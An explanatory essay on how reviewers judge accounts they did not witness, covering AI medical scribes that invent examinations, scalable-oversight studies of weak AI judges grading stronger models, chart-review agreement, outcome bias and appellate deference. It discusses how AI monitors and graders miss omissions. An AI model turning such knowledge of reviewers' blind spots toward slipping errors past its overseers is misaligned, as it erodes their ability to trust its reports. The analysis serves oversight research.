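# Reviewing AI Accounts of Events the Reviewer Did Not Witness

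## What is missing when the reviewer was not there?

People use written accounts to learn about events they did not see. A hospital learns about a consultation from the note, and a prosecutor learns about an arrest from the police report. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it, now draft many of these accounts. They also report on their own work, such as hours of programming. A reviewer, either a person or another AI system, then has to judge whether the account is right, usually without having been present at the event.

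Ambient scribes are software that turns the audio of a medical visit into a draft note for the clinician to sign. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not do so over the phone. The draft note nevertheless included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found examinations invented in this way in notes from two of the three commercial scribes they audited.

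Such a section doesn't look odd, since notes of ordinary visits have one too. The clinician who took the call could remember what happened and delete it. A colleague who opens the file a month later has no memory of the call and will probably assume a doctor saw the rash.

### From event to verdict

The event is what happened, here the phone call. The record is whatever a person or device captured of it, such as a recording, transcript, chart or log. The account is the description under review, here the note. A reviewer reads the account, with or without the record, and reaches a verdict. Information can be lost at every step, and false material can enter well before the reviewer sees anything.

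Some errors start with the recording. In Heber City, Utah, a police body camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* from a television in the background, and the report-writing software produced a report in which the officer turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) retells the story from the local station FOX 13. Transcription adds other errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as the Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol as "patient reports no fun". Records that people write themselves can also be unreliable. *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, a qualitative study of nursing in China, lists missing data, premature entries and fabrication.

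More information is lost when software turns the record into an account. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues audited, the clinician tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis. The note includes the resulting advice but omits the diagnosis. In another, the clinician asks about allergies and the recording misses the patient's reply, yet the note lists a definite aspirin allergy. A reviewer who played that recording could tell that it doesn't support the note's claim, but someone would have to ask the patient whether the allergy is real, because the recording doesn't contain the answer.

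Even an intact record may not settle the reviewer's question. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) defines a record as answering a yes-or-no question only if its contents determine the true answer. One of Janssen's examples is the log of an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in steps with software tools. The log may show that the agent sent something, when it was sent, and that the agent had permission, without showing whether the content was protected data. Securing the log against tampering does not help, because the log never contained that fact.

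The verdict loses detail too. A signature under a note does not show which lines the signer checked. As Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a score from 1 to 5 carries at most about 2.3 bits of information, which leaves little room to record which sentence was wrong and why. This matters most when the verdict is used to train the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people grade or compare a model's outputs, and training then pushes the model towards what the graders preferred. The grader is then an overseer as well as a reviewer, and a mistaken grade becomes part of the training. Because people cannot read everything that models write, a second language model, called an AI judge, often does the grading.

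Errors in an account come in two basic forms. A commission error is a false or invented statement, like the rash examination or the aspirin allergy. An omission error leaves out something important that happened, like the gastroenteritis. Auditors often use finer categories. Fox and colleagues separate wrong statements from added ones and have a further class for misplaced text, while the physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. For a reviewer who was absent, though, the division between commission and omission matters most. A suspicious reader can point at a commission error and ask for evidence, but an omission leaves no text to point at, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put it in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. *For the record*, a review of scribe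 software in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes the same observation about human editors, who have to recognise that something is absent.

Omissions are also harder to define. A concise note rightly leaves out most of what people said, so deciding whether an omission is an error means judging how important the missing detail is. That judgement can be unreliable. When two AI models graded the importance of the same clinical details without a written rubric, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

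### Lacking the facts, the skill or the time

Reviewers miss errors for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Some lack facts that the account's author had (an information gap). Some have the facts but cannot evaluate them (a skill gap). Others may have access to the facts and be able to evaluate them, but have no time to look.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studies the first two handicaps in separate tasks. In the reading-comprehension tasks, the judge lacked information because the AI systems advising it could read an article that it could not. In the mathematics, logic and coding tasks, everyone saw the same question, but the weaker judge lacked ability. Giving the judge the article removes the first handicap completely, but the second has no equivalent fix because the judge already has the whole problem.

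Real cases often mix the two. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a non-technical chief executive who supervises an AI coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the login module. When it inspects the code, it finds that the rewrite will expose a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations run in a certain order. The executive has not seen the code, which is an information gap. But even if the agent sent every file, the executive could not spot the problem. A senior engineer who had not seen the code could find the fault once given the files.

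Patent examiners are one example of reviewers who lack time. When they are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that they then search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less valid on average. The examiners have presumably not become less skilled, and the earlier inventions they need to find are as available as before. Clinicians reviewing medical notes face similar pressure. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which adds up to an hour and a half for twenty patients a day.

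In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer received drafts with planted errors and a fixed number of lookups to check them, with nine being enough to cover every line. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. A reviewer who never opens the source misses the same errors as one who has no source, so an observer can mistake a lack of time for a lack of information. More time helps only the reviewer who has a source to open. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. In its framework, catching errors depends on how detectable they are and on the overseer's capabilities, while available time belongs to the organisation around the overseer.

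The research field closest to these questions is scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisor. Its definitions differ on what the supervisor lacks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two of them. Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with making effective use of limited human oversight in training, which is close to a shortage of time. Bowman and colleagues (2022) wrote of systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand", which is a skill gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes the problem as less capable systems overseeing more capable ones.

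This literature has given missing facts less weight than differences in ability. Kenton and colleagues described the judges in earlier experiments as "artificially" limited, because they could see only short quotations from the article, and argued that the gap should ideally come from differences in ability as well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes the same point. This is a fair criticism of experiments meant to simulate superhuman AI, but someone reading the note of a phone call they were not on really does lack information about it.

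### What the account alone can reveal

A reviewer who has only the account can still catch some errors. Some of the notes that Fox and colleagues audited record a thumb splint as applied but contradict this in their own plan section, so a check for internal consistency would find the error. Another note lists a temperature that the patient took at home among the measured vital signs, as 13.7°C, which is implausible for a conscious patient. One patient whose name was inaudible appears in the note as "Gemzar", which any reader who knows that this is a brand of chemotherapy would recognize as a mistake. The frog in Utah is also an error that a reviewer could catch from the account alone. SmarterArticles calls it the safest error the technology can make, because nobody would approve the report.

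Other errors leave no such trace. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, but the note says "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the intended dose and still looks plausible. Another note records a maternal grandmother's cancer as the mother's. Either history is plausible, so rereading the note won't show which is correct. SmarterArticles gives a police example, the difference between a suspect reaching toward his waistband and reaching into it.

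A reviewer who judges accounts by their plausibility will query some true ones, because unusual things do happen, and pass some false ones. Language models are good at producing what usually appears in a given place, so their inventions may well be plausible enough to pass. Fox and colleagues expect fluent inventions to be easy to overlook, though their audit did not measure what clinicians catch when they sign.

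### The limit on accuracy

Kumar and colleagues describe a case that shows why reading more carefully does not solve the problem. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that the cost could not be determined from them, although one passage gave a price range per square foot. An AI judge that saw only the answer found no fault with it in three runs. The same judge flagged the error when it could also see the passages. The cautious answer would have been correct if none of the passages had included a price. A judge that sees only the answer must give the same verdict in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them.

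The argument can be stated exactly. Let *a* be an account and *v* the verdict it deserves, and let P(*a*, *v*) be the share of all cases in which the account reads *a* and deserves *v*. The reviewer sees *a* and has to choose. Choosing *v* makes the reviewer right in a share P(*a*, *v*) of cases, so the best choice is whichever verdict has the larger share. Adding this up over all possible accounts gives the highest accuracy that any reviewer can reach:

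best accuracy = Σₐ maxᵥ P(*a*, *v*)

Suppose that 100 notes contain the identical line "chest examined, clear" and offer no other clue. In 90 of them the line is true, and in 10 the examination never took place. A reviewer who accepts every note is right 90 times but catches no errors. A reviewer who rejects ten notes at random is right only about 82 times, because on average nine of those ten are true. A professor of medicine or a more capable AI judge can do no better than a student here, because the notes do not differ. Kumar and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. General knowledge can help only where it bears on a difference between the cases.

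Higher stakes don't help the reviewer tell the notes apart either. If accepting an invented examination does 20 times the harm of a needless query, then querying all 100 notes does less harm (90 units) than accepting them all (200 units). The sensible policy is now to query every note, which still treats them all alike.

Further evidence can help the reviewer tell true examinations from invented ones. Suppose the appointment system shows which consultations took place by telephone, and that eight of the ten invented examinations come from calls while all 90 true ones come from visits in person. With that single field, and no recording or transcript, the reviewer can reject the eight notes from calls, accept the other 92, and be right 98 times out of 100. Some facts are less useful. If short visits account for 30 true examinations and 6 invented ones, and long visits for 60 and 4, "true" is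 still the better guess in both groups, so the best accuracy stays at 90%. But a reviewer with time to play only a few recordings would know to start with the short visits, where one examination in six is invented, compared with one in sixteen for long visits.

Extra evidence cannot lower the limit, since a reviewer can always ignore it. In the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved the general form of this result, that a noisier version of some information is never worth more than the original to an ideal decision maker, whatever the decision or the stakes. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Multi-agent decision making*. A note that software wrote from a recording alone is a noisier version of that recording in this sense, but a note that the clinician has corrected from memory is not, because it may contain things the microphone missed.

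The theorem applies to an ideal reviewer, who knows how often each account is true and weighs every item correctly. Real reviewers can do worse when they have more to read. When Kumar and colleagues gave their AI judge a plausible but wrong document alongside the answers, the judge raised more complaints about answers that had nothing wrong with them.

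## How well can medical care be judged from the chart?

Doctors have judged each other's care from charts for decades, usually without having met the patient. Some researchers have also recorded the visits, which let them check the chart against what happened. The chart is both the clinician's account of the visit and the record a later reviewer uses to judge the care, so if the account is wrong, the reviewer is working from wrong information.

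### Notes compared with recordings

In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), trained observers shadowed emergency doctors at two teaching hospitals. The doctors were licensed but still in specialist training, and they believed they had joined a time-and-motion study. When they learned the real purpose, three of the twelve withdrew their data, which left nine doctors and 180 encounters. The observers ticked off each examination on a checklist while audio recorders captured the conversation. Researchers who had not seen the observers' data then reviewed the signed notes.

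The notes listed far more than the recordings and observers confirmed. Doctors group their questions about symptoms by body system, such as the heart or the skin. The typical note covered 14 systems, while the typical recording supported five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of all the systems listed in the notes. Much of the gap comes from a stock phrase saying that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that phrase, the share rises to 54.2%. For physical examinations, the researchers counted only entries that imply a visible action, such as listening to the lungs with a stethoscope. Observers confirmed 53.2% of these entries.

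Some of the unconfirmed examinations may have taken place. Supervising doctors also signed the notes and could edit them, so an entry may describe something a supervisor did while the observer was following the trainee. But the researchers gave the doctors the benefit of the doubt when a symptom could belong to more than one system.

The unsupported entries were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the complaint. Among patients with gastrointestinal or genitourinary complaints, 3 of 55 documented examinations of those regions had no support, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The numbers are small, but a reviewer can use this pattern because the chart records the complaint. The complaint helps in the same way as the appointment type in the earlier example of the 100 chest examinations. A reviewer can reasonably trust the abdominal examination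 of a patient with stomach pain and give very little weight to the entry of normal eardrums in the same note.

Clinicians may behave differently when they know they are being observed, so some researchers send actors who pose as patients and secretly record the visit. Saul Weiner and colleagues did this with 36 physicians in a 2020 study. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, by a separate team (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024), summarises the results. In 105 visits, the notes left out 455 findings and documented 181 falsely, or about four omissions and nearly two false entries per visit.

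Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, sent actors posing as patients on 217 visits to primary care practices in New Jersey. Tasks that the clinician had not performed appeared in the notes 18% of the time. The researchers then showed each clinician how their notes differed from recordings of the visits, and sent more actors. The rate fell only to 16%, even though the clinicians now knew that someone was checking their notes.

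In a 2024 study, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues filmed 49 consultations between real patients and 11 clinicians at Veterans Affairs clinics in the American Midwest, then compared the transcripts with the notes. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers could not find in the transcript. Some of it may have come from examinations done in silence, although the reviewers were looking for information that they expected a transcript to contain. Notes were also more likely to cover psychosocial issues fully when the clinician raised them (92% of visits) than when the patient did (45%).

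The reviewers also rated the notes from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Internal consistency scored highest (4.6), followed by comprehensibility and succinctness (4.5 each). Accuracy (4.0) and thoroughness (3.7) scored lowest. A reviewer who has only the note can judge its consistency and clarity, but needs the transcript to judge the two lowest-scoring qualities.

On a surgical ward round, a junior doctor usually writes the note while a senior one talks. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 of these bedside encounters at two Australian hospitals. A senior clinician sorted what people had said by importance, and the researchers then looked for each point in the notes. They classed 1,230 points as major, meaning that leaving them out would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge. The notes had 67.6% of these right, contradicted 4.1% and omitted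 28.3%. (The paper's abstract adds the last two figures together and describes the whole 32.4% as omitted.)

There were few contradictions, but some would be very hard to spot from the chart. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", and the note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". A stomach tube had drained 100 mL, but the note recorded 600 mL. Other errors can be detected from other entries in the chart. One note planned a bile-duct procedure for that day, although the patient had already had it the day before, which an earlier entry should show.

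The most accurate intern got 88.9% of the major points right and the least accurate 35.5%, and time in the job made no measurable difference to accuracy. Knowing who wrote a note could therefore help a reviewer decide whether to trust it, but only if the reviewer also knew that person's past error rate, which hospitals don't normally measure this way.

Totals can hide these errors, because a note that omits one thing the doctor did and invents another still gives the right count of completed tasks. In *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009), Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues reviewed 15 reports that compared direct observation with charts, patients' reports or clinicians' own reports. They considered comparisons of average scores inappropriate and judged that only four of the reports had used suitable statistics. The accuracy of chart review also varied considerably between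 clinical actions, so a single figure for it would mean little. People wrote the notes in all these studies, often with templates, so anyone evaluating AI-written notes should not assume that human-written notes are accurate.

### What patients find in their own notes

Patients were at the visit, and many can now read the note online. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients of three American health systems. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21.1% said they had found a mistake other than a spelling error, and 42% of those considered it serious.

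Some of these patients knew things that no reader of the chart could have known. A pianist who had gone to the doctor because of hand pain found a note that reported no pain. Another patient spent five days emptying a drain from a hip incision, then read that the surgeon had closed the incision without one. Others said their notes recorded examinations and counselling that, as they remembered it, had never taken place.

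A patient who was present can still fail to recognise an error. Patients who worked in health care reported mistakes more often than others (31% against 19%), perhaps because they understood more of what they read. Compared with professional reviewers, patients often have a smaller information gap but a larger skill gap.

The 21.1% is a share of patients, not of notes. It was 9.9% among people who had read one note and 27% among those who had read four or more. Only about a fifth of the invited patients responded, and nobody checked their reports against a recording. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* points out that some of the reported mistakes may be disagreements with the clinician.

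Other surveys give quite different rates. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records. But among the mental health patients in *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a Swedish survey, half reported an error and about a third reported an omission. Psychiatric notes presumably contain more interpretation that patients can dispute.

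### How a chart review works

Hospitals and researchers also use charts to estimate how often medical care harms patients. The usual method follows the Harvard Medical Practice Study (1991), which examined 30,121 admissions to 51 American hospitals in 1984. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) describes that study and seven later ones of the same kind.

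Trained nurses first screen the charts for triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong. Typical triggers are an unplanned readmission, a drug reaction and an infection caught in hospital. The Harvard study used 18 triggers. Charts without a trigger get no further review.

A physician then reads each remaining chart and decides whether it describes an adverse event, which is an unintended injury or complication that was caused by medical care rather than the illness and that prolonged the stay, left the patient disabled at discharge or caused death. Because the cause is often uncertain, the physician usually scores their confidence that care was responsible on a six-point scale, and the researchers decide which scores count as adverse events. Many studies use a similar scale for whether the event was preventable. The Harvard team asked instead about negligence, meaning care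 below the standard reasonably expected of an average physician.

Finally, a second physician reviews some or all of the same charts so that researchers can measure agreement. In the Harvard study, two physicians reviewed each chart that passed the screening. The study found adverse events in 3.8% of patients.

The nurses can find a trigger only if someone wrote it down. If staff left a drug reaction out of the chart, the case probably never reaches a physician reviewer, and adding a second physician reviewer would not catch it.

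The choice of cut-off matters too. Two of the studies that de Vries and colleagues compared each used more than 14,000 charts from 1992, drawn from 28 hospitals. The Australian team counted any case with a causation score of 2 or more and found adverse events in 16.6% of patients, while the American team required a score of at least 4 and found them in 3.2%. A New Zealand team also used the lower cut-off, and its rate of 12.9% is the second highest of the eight studies. The cut-off does not explain the whole difference, because the studies also differed in which events they included, for example those discovered only after the patient had gone home.

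### Measuring agreement

Suppose two physicians review the same 100 charts, and each flags 10 as containing an adverse event. They both flag five of the same charts, and they both pass 85. They agree on 90 of the 100 charts, but when one flags a chart, the other also flags it only half the time.

The figure of 90% is high mainly because most charts are uneventful. Two people who each flagged 10 charts at random would both flag a given chart with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would agree on 82% of charts without reading any of them. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers actually cover:

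kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The same 90% agreement gives a different kappa if adverse events are common. If each physician flags 50 of 100 charts and 45 of those charts are the same, chance agreement is only 50%, and kappa is 0.8. So kappas from studies with very different event rates are not strictly comparable.

Both physicians in the first example would also report the same overall rate, 10%, while disagreeing about half of the cases they identified. A stable rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers can identify the right charts.

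### Harm and preventability

Reviewers agree moderately well on whether an adverse event occurred. Kappa was 0.61 in the Harvard study and ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 in the studies that de Vries and colleagues reviewed.

Reviewers often agree less on whether an adverse event was preventable than on whether it occurred. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had a committee at a Dutch hospital review the charts of 50 deceased patients a second time, without access to its earlier verdicts. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.64 for whether there had been an adverse event but only 0.32 for whether it was preventable. The committee changed its verdict on preventability for eight of 23 events, seven of them from preventable to not preventable. When a different specialist presented the case the second time, kappa for preventability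 was 0.03, but that subgroup was tiny and the confidence interval reaches 0.55.

The pattern has exceptions. In a Canadian study included in the review by de Vries and colleagues, kappa was 0.45 for whether care caused the injury and 0.69 for whether the injury was preventable.

Klein and colleagues suspect that reviewers disagree because nobody has defined preventability clearly. Woo, Cragg and colleagues (2018) provide some evidence against this in *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, where the ratings seem to have depended more on the reviewer than on the definition. A pharmacist and a physician independently rated 1,356 harmful drug events with three methods. In one, they judged whether best practice would have avoided the event. In another, they looked for errors and for risks that staff could have reduced. The third was a fixed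 list of questions that produced the rating automatically. Kappa between the two reviewers was 0.53, 0.55 and 0.55. After the reviewers discussed their disagreements and settled on joint ratings, the three methods agreed almost perfectly (0.88 to 0.99).

The fixed questions labelled 45% of events "definitely" preventable, compared with 6% under the best-practice method, although both methods rated roughly two-thirds as at least probably preventable. Reviewers considered the automatic "definitely" label too strong. For instance, a toxic drug level in the blood triggered it even when the cause might have been unpredictable.

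Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but the higher agreement figures are easy to misread. For *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* (2016), Okoniewska, Santana and colleagues telephoned patients a month after discharge and asked about new or worsening symptoms. Pairs of physicians then read a summary of the interview together with the discharge summary, and judged whether medical care or the illness had caused the symptoms. Their kappas were 0.14, 0.30 and 0.33. Reviewers who disagreed could meet to discuss the case and rate it again, after which the kappas were 0.62, 0.67 and 0.76.

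Once two physicians have discussed a case, their ratings are no longer independent. One may have pointed out a line in the chart that the other had missed, which would be an improvement, or may have just been more persuasive. A better test is whether separate pairs reach the same conclusion after each has discussed the case. Hofer and colleagues ran this test in a 2000 study cited by Klein and colleagues. Kappa was 0.36 before discussion and 0.40 after it. Discussion may have brought the members of each pair closer together, but it barely increased agreement between pairs.

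Averaging several independent reviews is more reliable than using one, but high reliability takes many reviewers. If a single review has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviews as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If we treat the kappa of 0.36 as an ordinary reliability coefficient, it takes eight reviewers to get above 0.8 and sixteen to reach 0.9. According to Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007), most estimates of preventable deaths in American hospitals use one to three reviewers per case.

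They also warn that unreliable ratings can distort the overall rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 deaths were preventable. Reviewers recognise 16 of them but also wrongly flag 5% of the other 980, which is 49 deaths. They would report a rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true 2%, and about three-quarters of the deaths they flagged would be mistakes. Estimates for rare events are especially vulnerable because there are so many ordinary cases to misjudge.

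The public argument about deaths from medical error depended on judgements like these. The US Institute of Medicine had estimated that up to 98,000 deaths a year were preventable. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* points out that the studies behind the Institute's report did not define preventable adverse events or formally test whether reviewers agreed about them. In 2001 Hayward and Hofer had physicians review 111 deaths at veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the physicians judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but rated only 6% as "probably or definitely" preventable. The study's national estimate was 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year.

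A commentary in APSF (2001), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, questioned this, arguing that the reviewers might have wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad. It also called the closeness of their 6% to the 8% in the Harvard study striking. But similar rates do not mean that the two groups of reviewers would have picked the same deaths, as the example with 100 charts shows. The commentary also notes that the 6% came before a further estimate of how many patients would have lived another three months, which no chart can show.

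### Knowing how the case ended

A reviewer usually knows what happened to the patient afterwards, which the treating doctor did not know at the time. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested how much this knowledge affects judgments of the care. They took 21 real cases in which something had gone wrong under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, with identical care but a permanent injury instead of a temporary one, or the reverse. They asked 112 practising anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate.

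The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and it is closely related to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened.

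A reviewer could defend using the outcome to judge care, because charts leave things out and a permanent injury may be a sign of an unrecorded error. This argument has some force for real charts, but experiments suggest that it doesn't fully explain why outcomes affect people's judgments. Baron and Hershey (1988) gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, and the participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. They still rated the decision maker's thinking as better when the result was good. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not count, even though outcomes had affected their own ratings.

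So a real reviewer, unlike the ideal one in Blackwell's theorem, can judge worse after learning a true fact. The outcome matters in judging whether the patient came to harm, but it should matter much less in judging whether the doctor decided reasonably given what was known at the time.

The standard method of chart review makes outcome bias hard to avoid. Triggers such as readmissions and infections select charts in which something went wrong, and the physician has to confirm an injury before considering whether it was preventable. In the Dutch study, every patient had died. Woo and colleagues noticed a similar problem with drug interactions, which reviewers considered probably preventable only if the patient was harmed.

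AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website run by the US government, recommends concealing the outcome from anyone who classifies diagnostic mistakes. One person can establish the injury while another judges the care using only the part of the chart up to the decision. Concealing the outcome would not correct errors or omissions in that part of the chart.

### Missing facts and differences of judgement

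Kappa cannot reveal an error that all the reviewers share. In the study by Berdahl and colleagues, two physicians who read the same notes agreed 96.3% of the time on which examinations the notes contained, but observers had confirmed only about half of the verifiable ones. The physicians agreed because they had correctly read the same text, and a third or a tenth reader would presumably have agreed as well. Reviewers would presumably also agree on the note that reads "Denies nausea or vomiting", even if it were wrong.

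Disagreement about preventability is a different problem. The charts had not changed when the Dutch committee reversed its verdicts, although the committee normally consults the doctors involved and so may have had slightly different information each time. In the experiment by Caplan and colleagues, both versions described the care identically, so missing facts about the care cannot explain why the ratings changed.

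A witness could correct many factual errors. The patient knows whether the doctor looked in their ears, and if someone read the figure aloud, a recording would show how much the stomach tube had drained. But whether an injury was preventable depends on what would have happened under different care, which nobody observed, so in Janssen's terms, even a complete recording of the event does not determine the answer. Witnesses can also have hindsight bias.

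The two problems often occur in the same case. The reviewers in the study by Woo and colleagues complained that some charts were vague or contradictory, and that they could not judge how well doctors had monitored a patient without the results of blood tests done at another institution. A fuller chart would not have settled their disagreements about what best practice was, since treatment guidelines sometimes contradict each other, or about whether to hold the patient, the prescriber or the health system responsible.

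It is unclear how much of the disagreement better records would remove. A direct test would give some reviewers the chart and others a full recording of the same care, then compare their verdicts with each other and with those of a panel that had both. None of the studies above did this. The studies with recordings checked whether the notes were true, and the studies of preventability used charts and summaries.

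Woo and colleagues discuss a case involving warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests. A patient arrives at the emergency department with a test result outside the safe range, and the automatic method rates the event as definitely preventable. The reviewers were less sure, because a passing illness can disturb the result without warning. The dates of earlier tests are missing, and they would show whether anyone had been monitoring the patient. But even if the last test was normal and a week old, the reviewers would still have to decide whether a careful doctor would have ordered another one sooner.

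## Can an appeal court judge facts from a written record?

Doctors who review charts mostly decide for themselves how far to trust the colleague who saw the patient, but appeal courts have rules about how far to trust the trial judge. When the losing side appeals, judges who did not attend the trial review the decision of the judge who did. They are two steps away from the event because witnesses describe it at trial, sometimes years later, and the appeal judges read a court reporter's transcript. The account under review is the trial judge's findings of fact, for example that a suspect let the police into his house, or that a city turned down an applicant because she was a woman.

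### What the appeal court receives

In the American federal courts, the record on appeal consists of the papers and exhibits the parties filed in the trial court, the transcript, and a certified copy of the docket entries, which list the filings and orders in the case. As the litigators Magnuson and Safranski explain, appeal courts work from this closed record and generally do not hear evidence. The judges cannot call a witness back to ask what she meant, and with narrow exceptions a lawyer cannot show them a document the trial judge never saw. Someone who finds such a document after the trial normally has to take it to the trial court, often before a deadline. English appeal courts can admit new evidence but rarely do.

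An appeal court is supposed to decide whether the trial court went wrong with the evidence it had, and a closed record suits that task. The record is much less suited to finding out whether the trial court's conclusion is true. If a witness lied and nobody produced the email that would have exposed the lie, the record may fully support a false finding.

### How far the appeal judges defer

Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, which lawyers call *de novo* review. The trial judge has no advantage on these questions, since anyone can read the statute. But in a civil case tried without a jury, Rule 52(a)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets an appeal court set aside the judge's finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous", and the appeal judges must take into account that the trial judge could assess the witnesses' credibility. The Supreme Court said in 1948 that a finding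 is clearly erroneous if the appeal judges, having considered all the evidence, have a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial court made a mistake.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). Eight people applied to run the city's recreation programme. Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher with college degrees, was the only woman. A committee of four men and one woman offered the job to a 24-year-old man. The trial judge found that the committee had rejected Anderson because of her sex. The court of appeals reviewed the evidence, disagreed and reversed the decision. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding.

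The Ninth Circuit's *Martino v. Popoff* (2021) quotes the test from the earlier case. If the trial judge's account of the evidence is plausible in light of the whole record, the appeal court may not reverse it, even if the appeal judges are sure they would have weighed the evidence differently. Where the evidence permits two views, choosing either cannot be clear error. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule in 1988 to a murder case in which the courts disagreed about whether the defence lawyers had deliberately held back a challenge to the jury. The record contained significant evidence for each court's answer, so the trial court's finding had to stand.

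One of the trial judge's disputed findings in Bessemer City was that the committee had seriously questioned only Anderson about how her spouse would feel about the job. A committee member had testified that she also said something to the successful candidate about his new bride. The Supreme Court thought the trial judge could reasonably have taken this remark as a joke. It said the witness's tone of voice might have made that obvious, although nobody could tell from the paper record.

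However, a trial judge cannot protect every finding by calling it a matter of credibility. The same opinion allows an appeal court to reverse if documents contradict the witness, or if the story is so inconsistent or implausible that no reasonable judge would believe it. Someone reading a medical note without the recording can make much the same checks. But if two witnesses tell coherent, plausible stories and no outside evidence contradicts either, the trial judge's choice between them can almost never be clear error.

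Justice Powell, in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, agreed that the court of appeals had misapplied the rule, but noted that it had meticulously reviewed the entire record. He worried that overburdened appeal courts would read the decision as permission to apply the rule without doing that work. The parties may not be able to tell whether a court deferred after reading everything or deferred to save time, because its judgment can use the same wording in either case.

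English appeal courts are similarly reluctant. They usually interfere with a finding of fact only if the trial judge was "plainly wrong", which in recent decisions means that no reasonable judge could have reached the same conclusion. Older decisions put more emphasis on the trial judge having seen the witnesses. In *Would you believe it?*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Leggatt (2022) quotes Lord Sumner's view from 1927 that not having seen the witnesses puts appeal judges "in a permanent position of disadvantage".

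### When the transcript is missing

Sometimes an appeal court has no transcript, because someone lost the tapes or nobody recorded the hearing. Rule 10(c) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure then lets the appealing side write a statement of the evidence from the best available means, including its own recollection. The other side has 14 days to object or propose amendments. The trial court then settles any differences and approves a text, which the clerk adds to the record.

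A written record can be made from quite limited sources. *Herring v. Kennedy-Herring Hardware Company*, decided in 1958, before the current rule, suggests using notes that the lawyers and the trial judge took at trial, supplemented by their memories and those of the witnesses.

The result is an account used in place of a record, but it is better checked than most medical notes. The draft is read by an opponent who was in the room and has a reason to look for omissions. The trial judge, who was also there, decides between the versions. The check is still not independent, because the judge settles the record that others will use to review the judge's own rulings. And if everyone has forgotten an exchange, nobody will object that the statement leaves it out.

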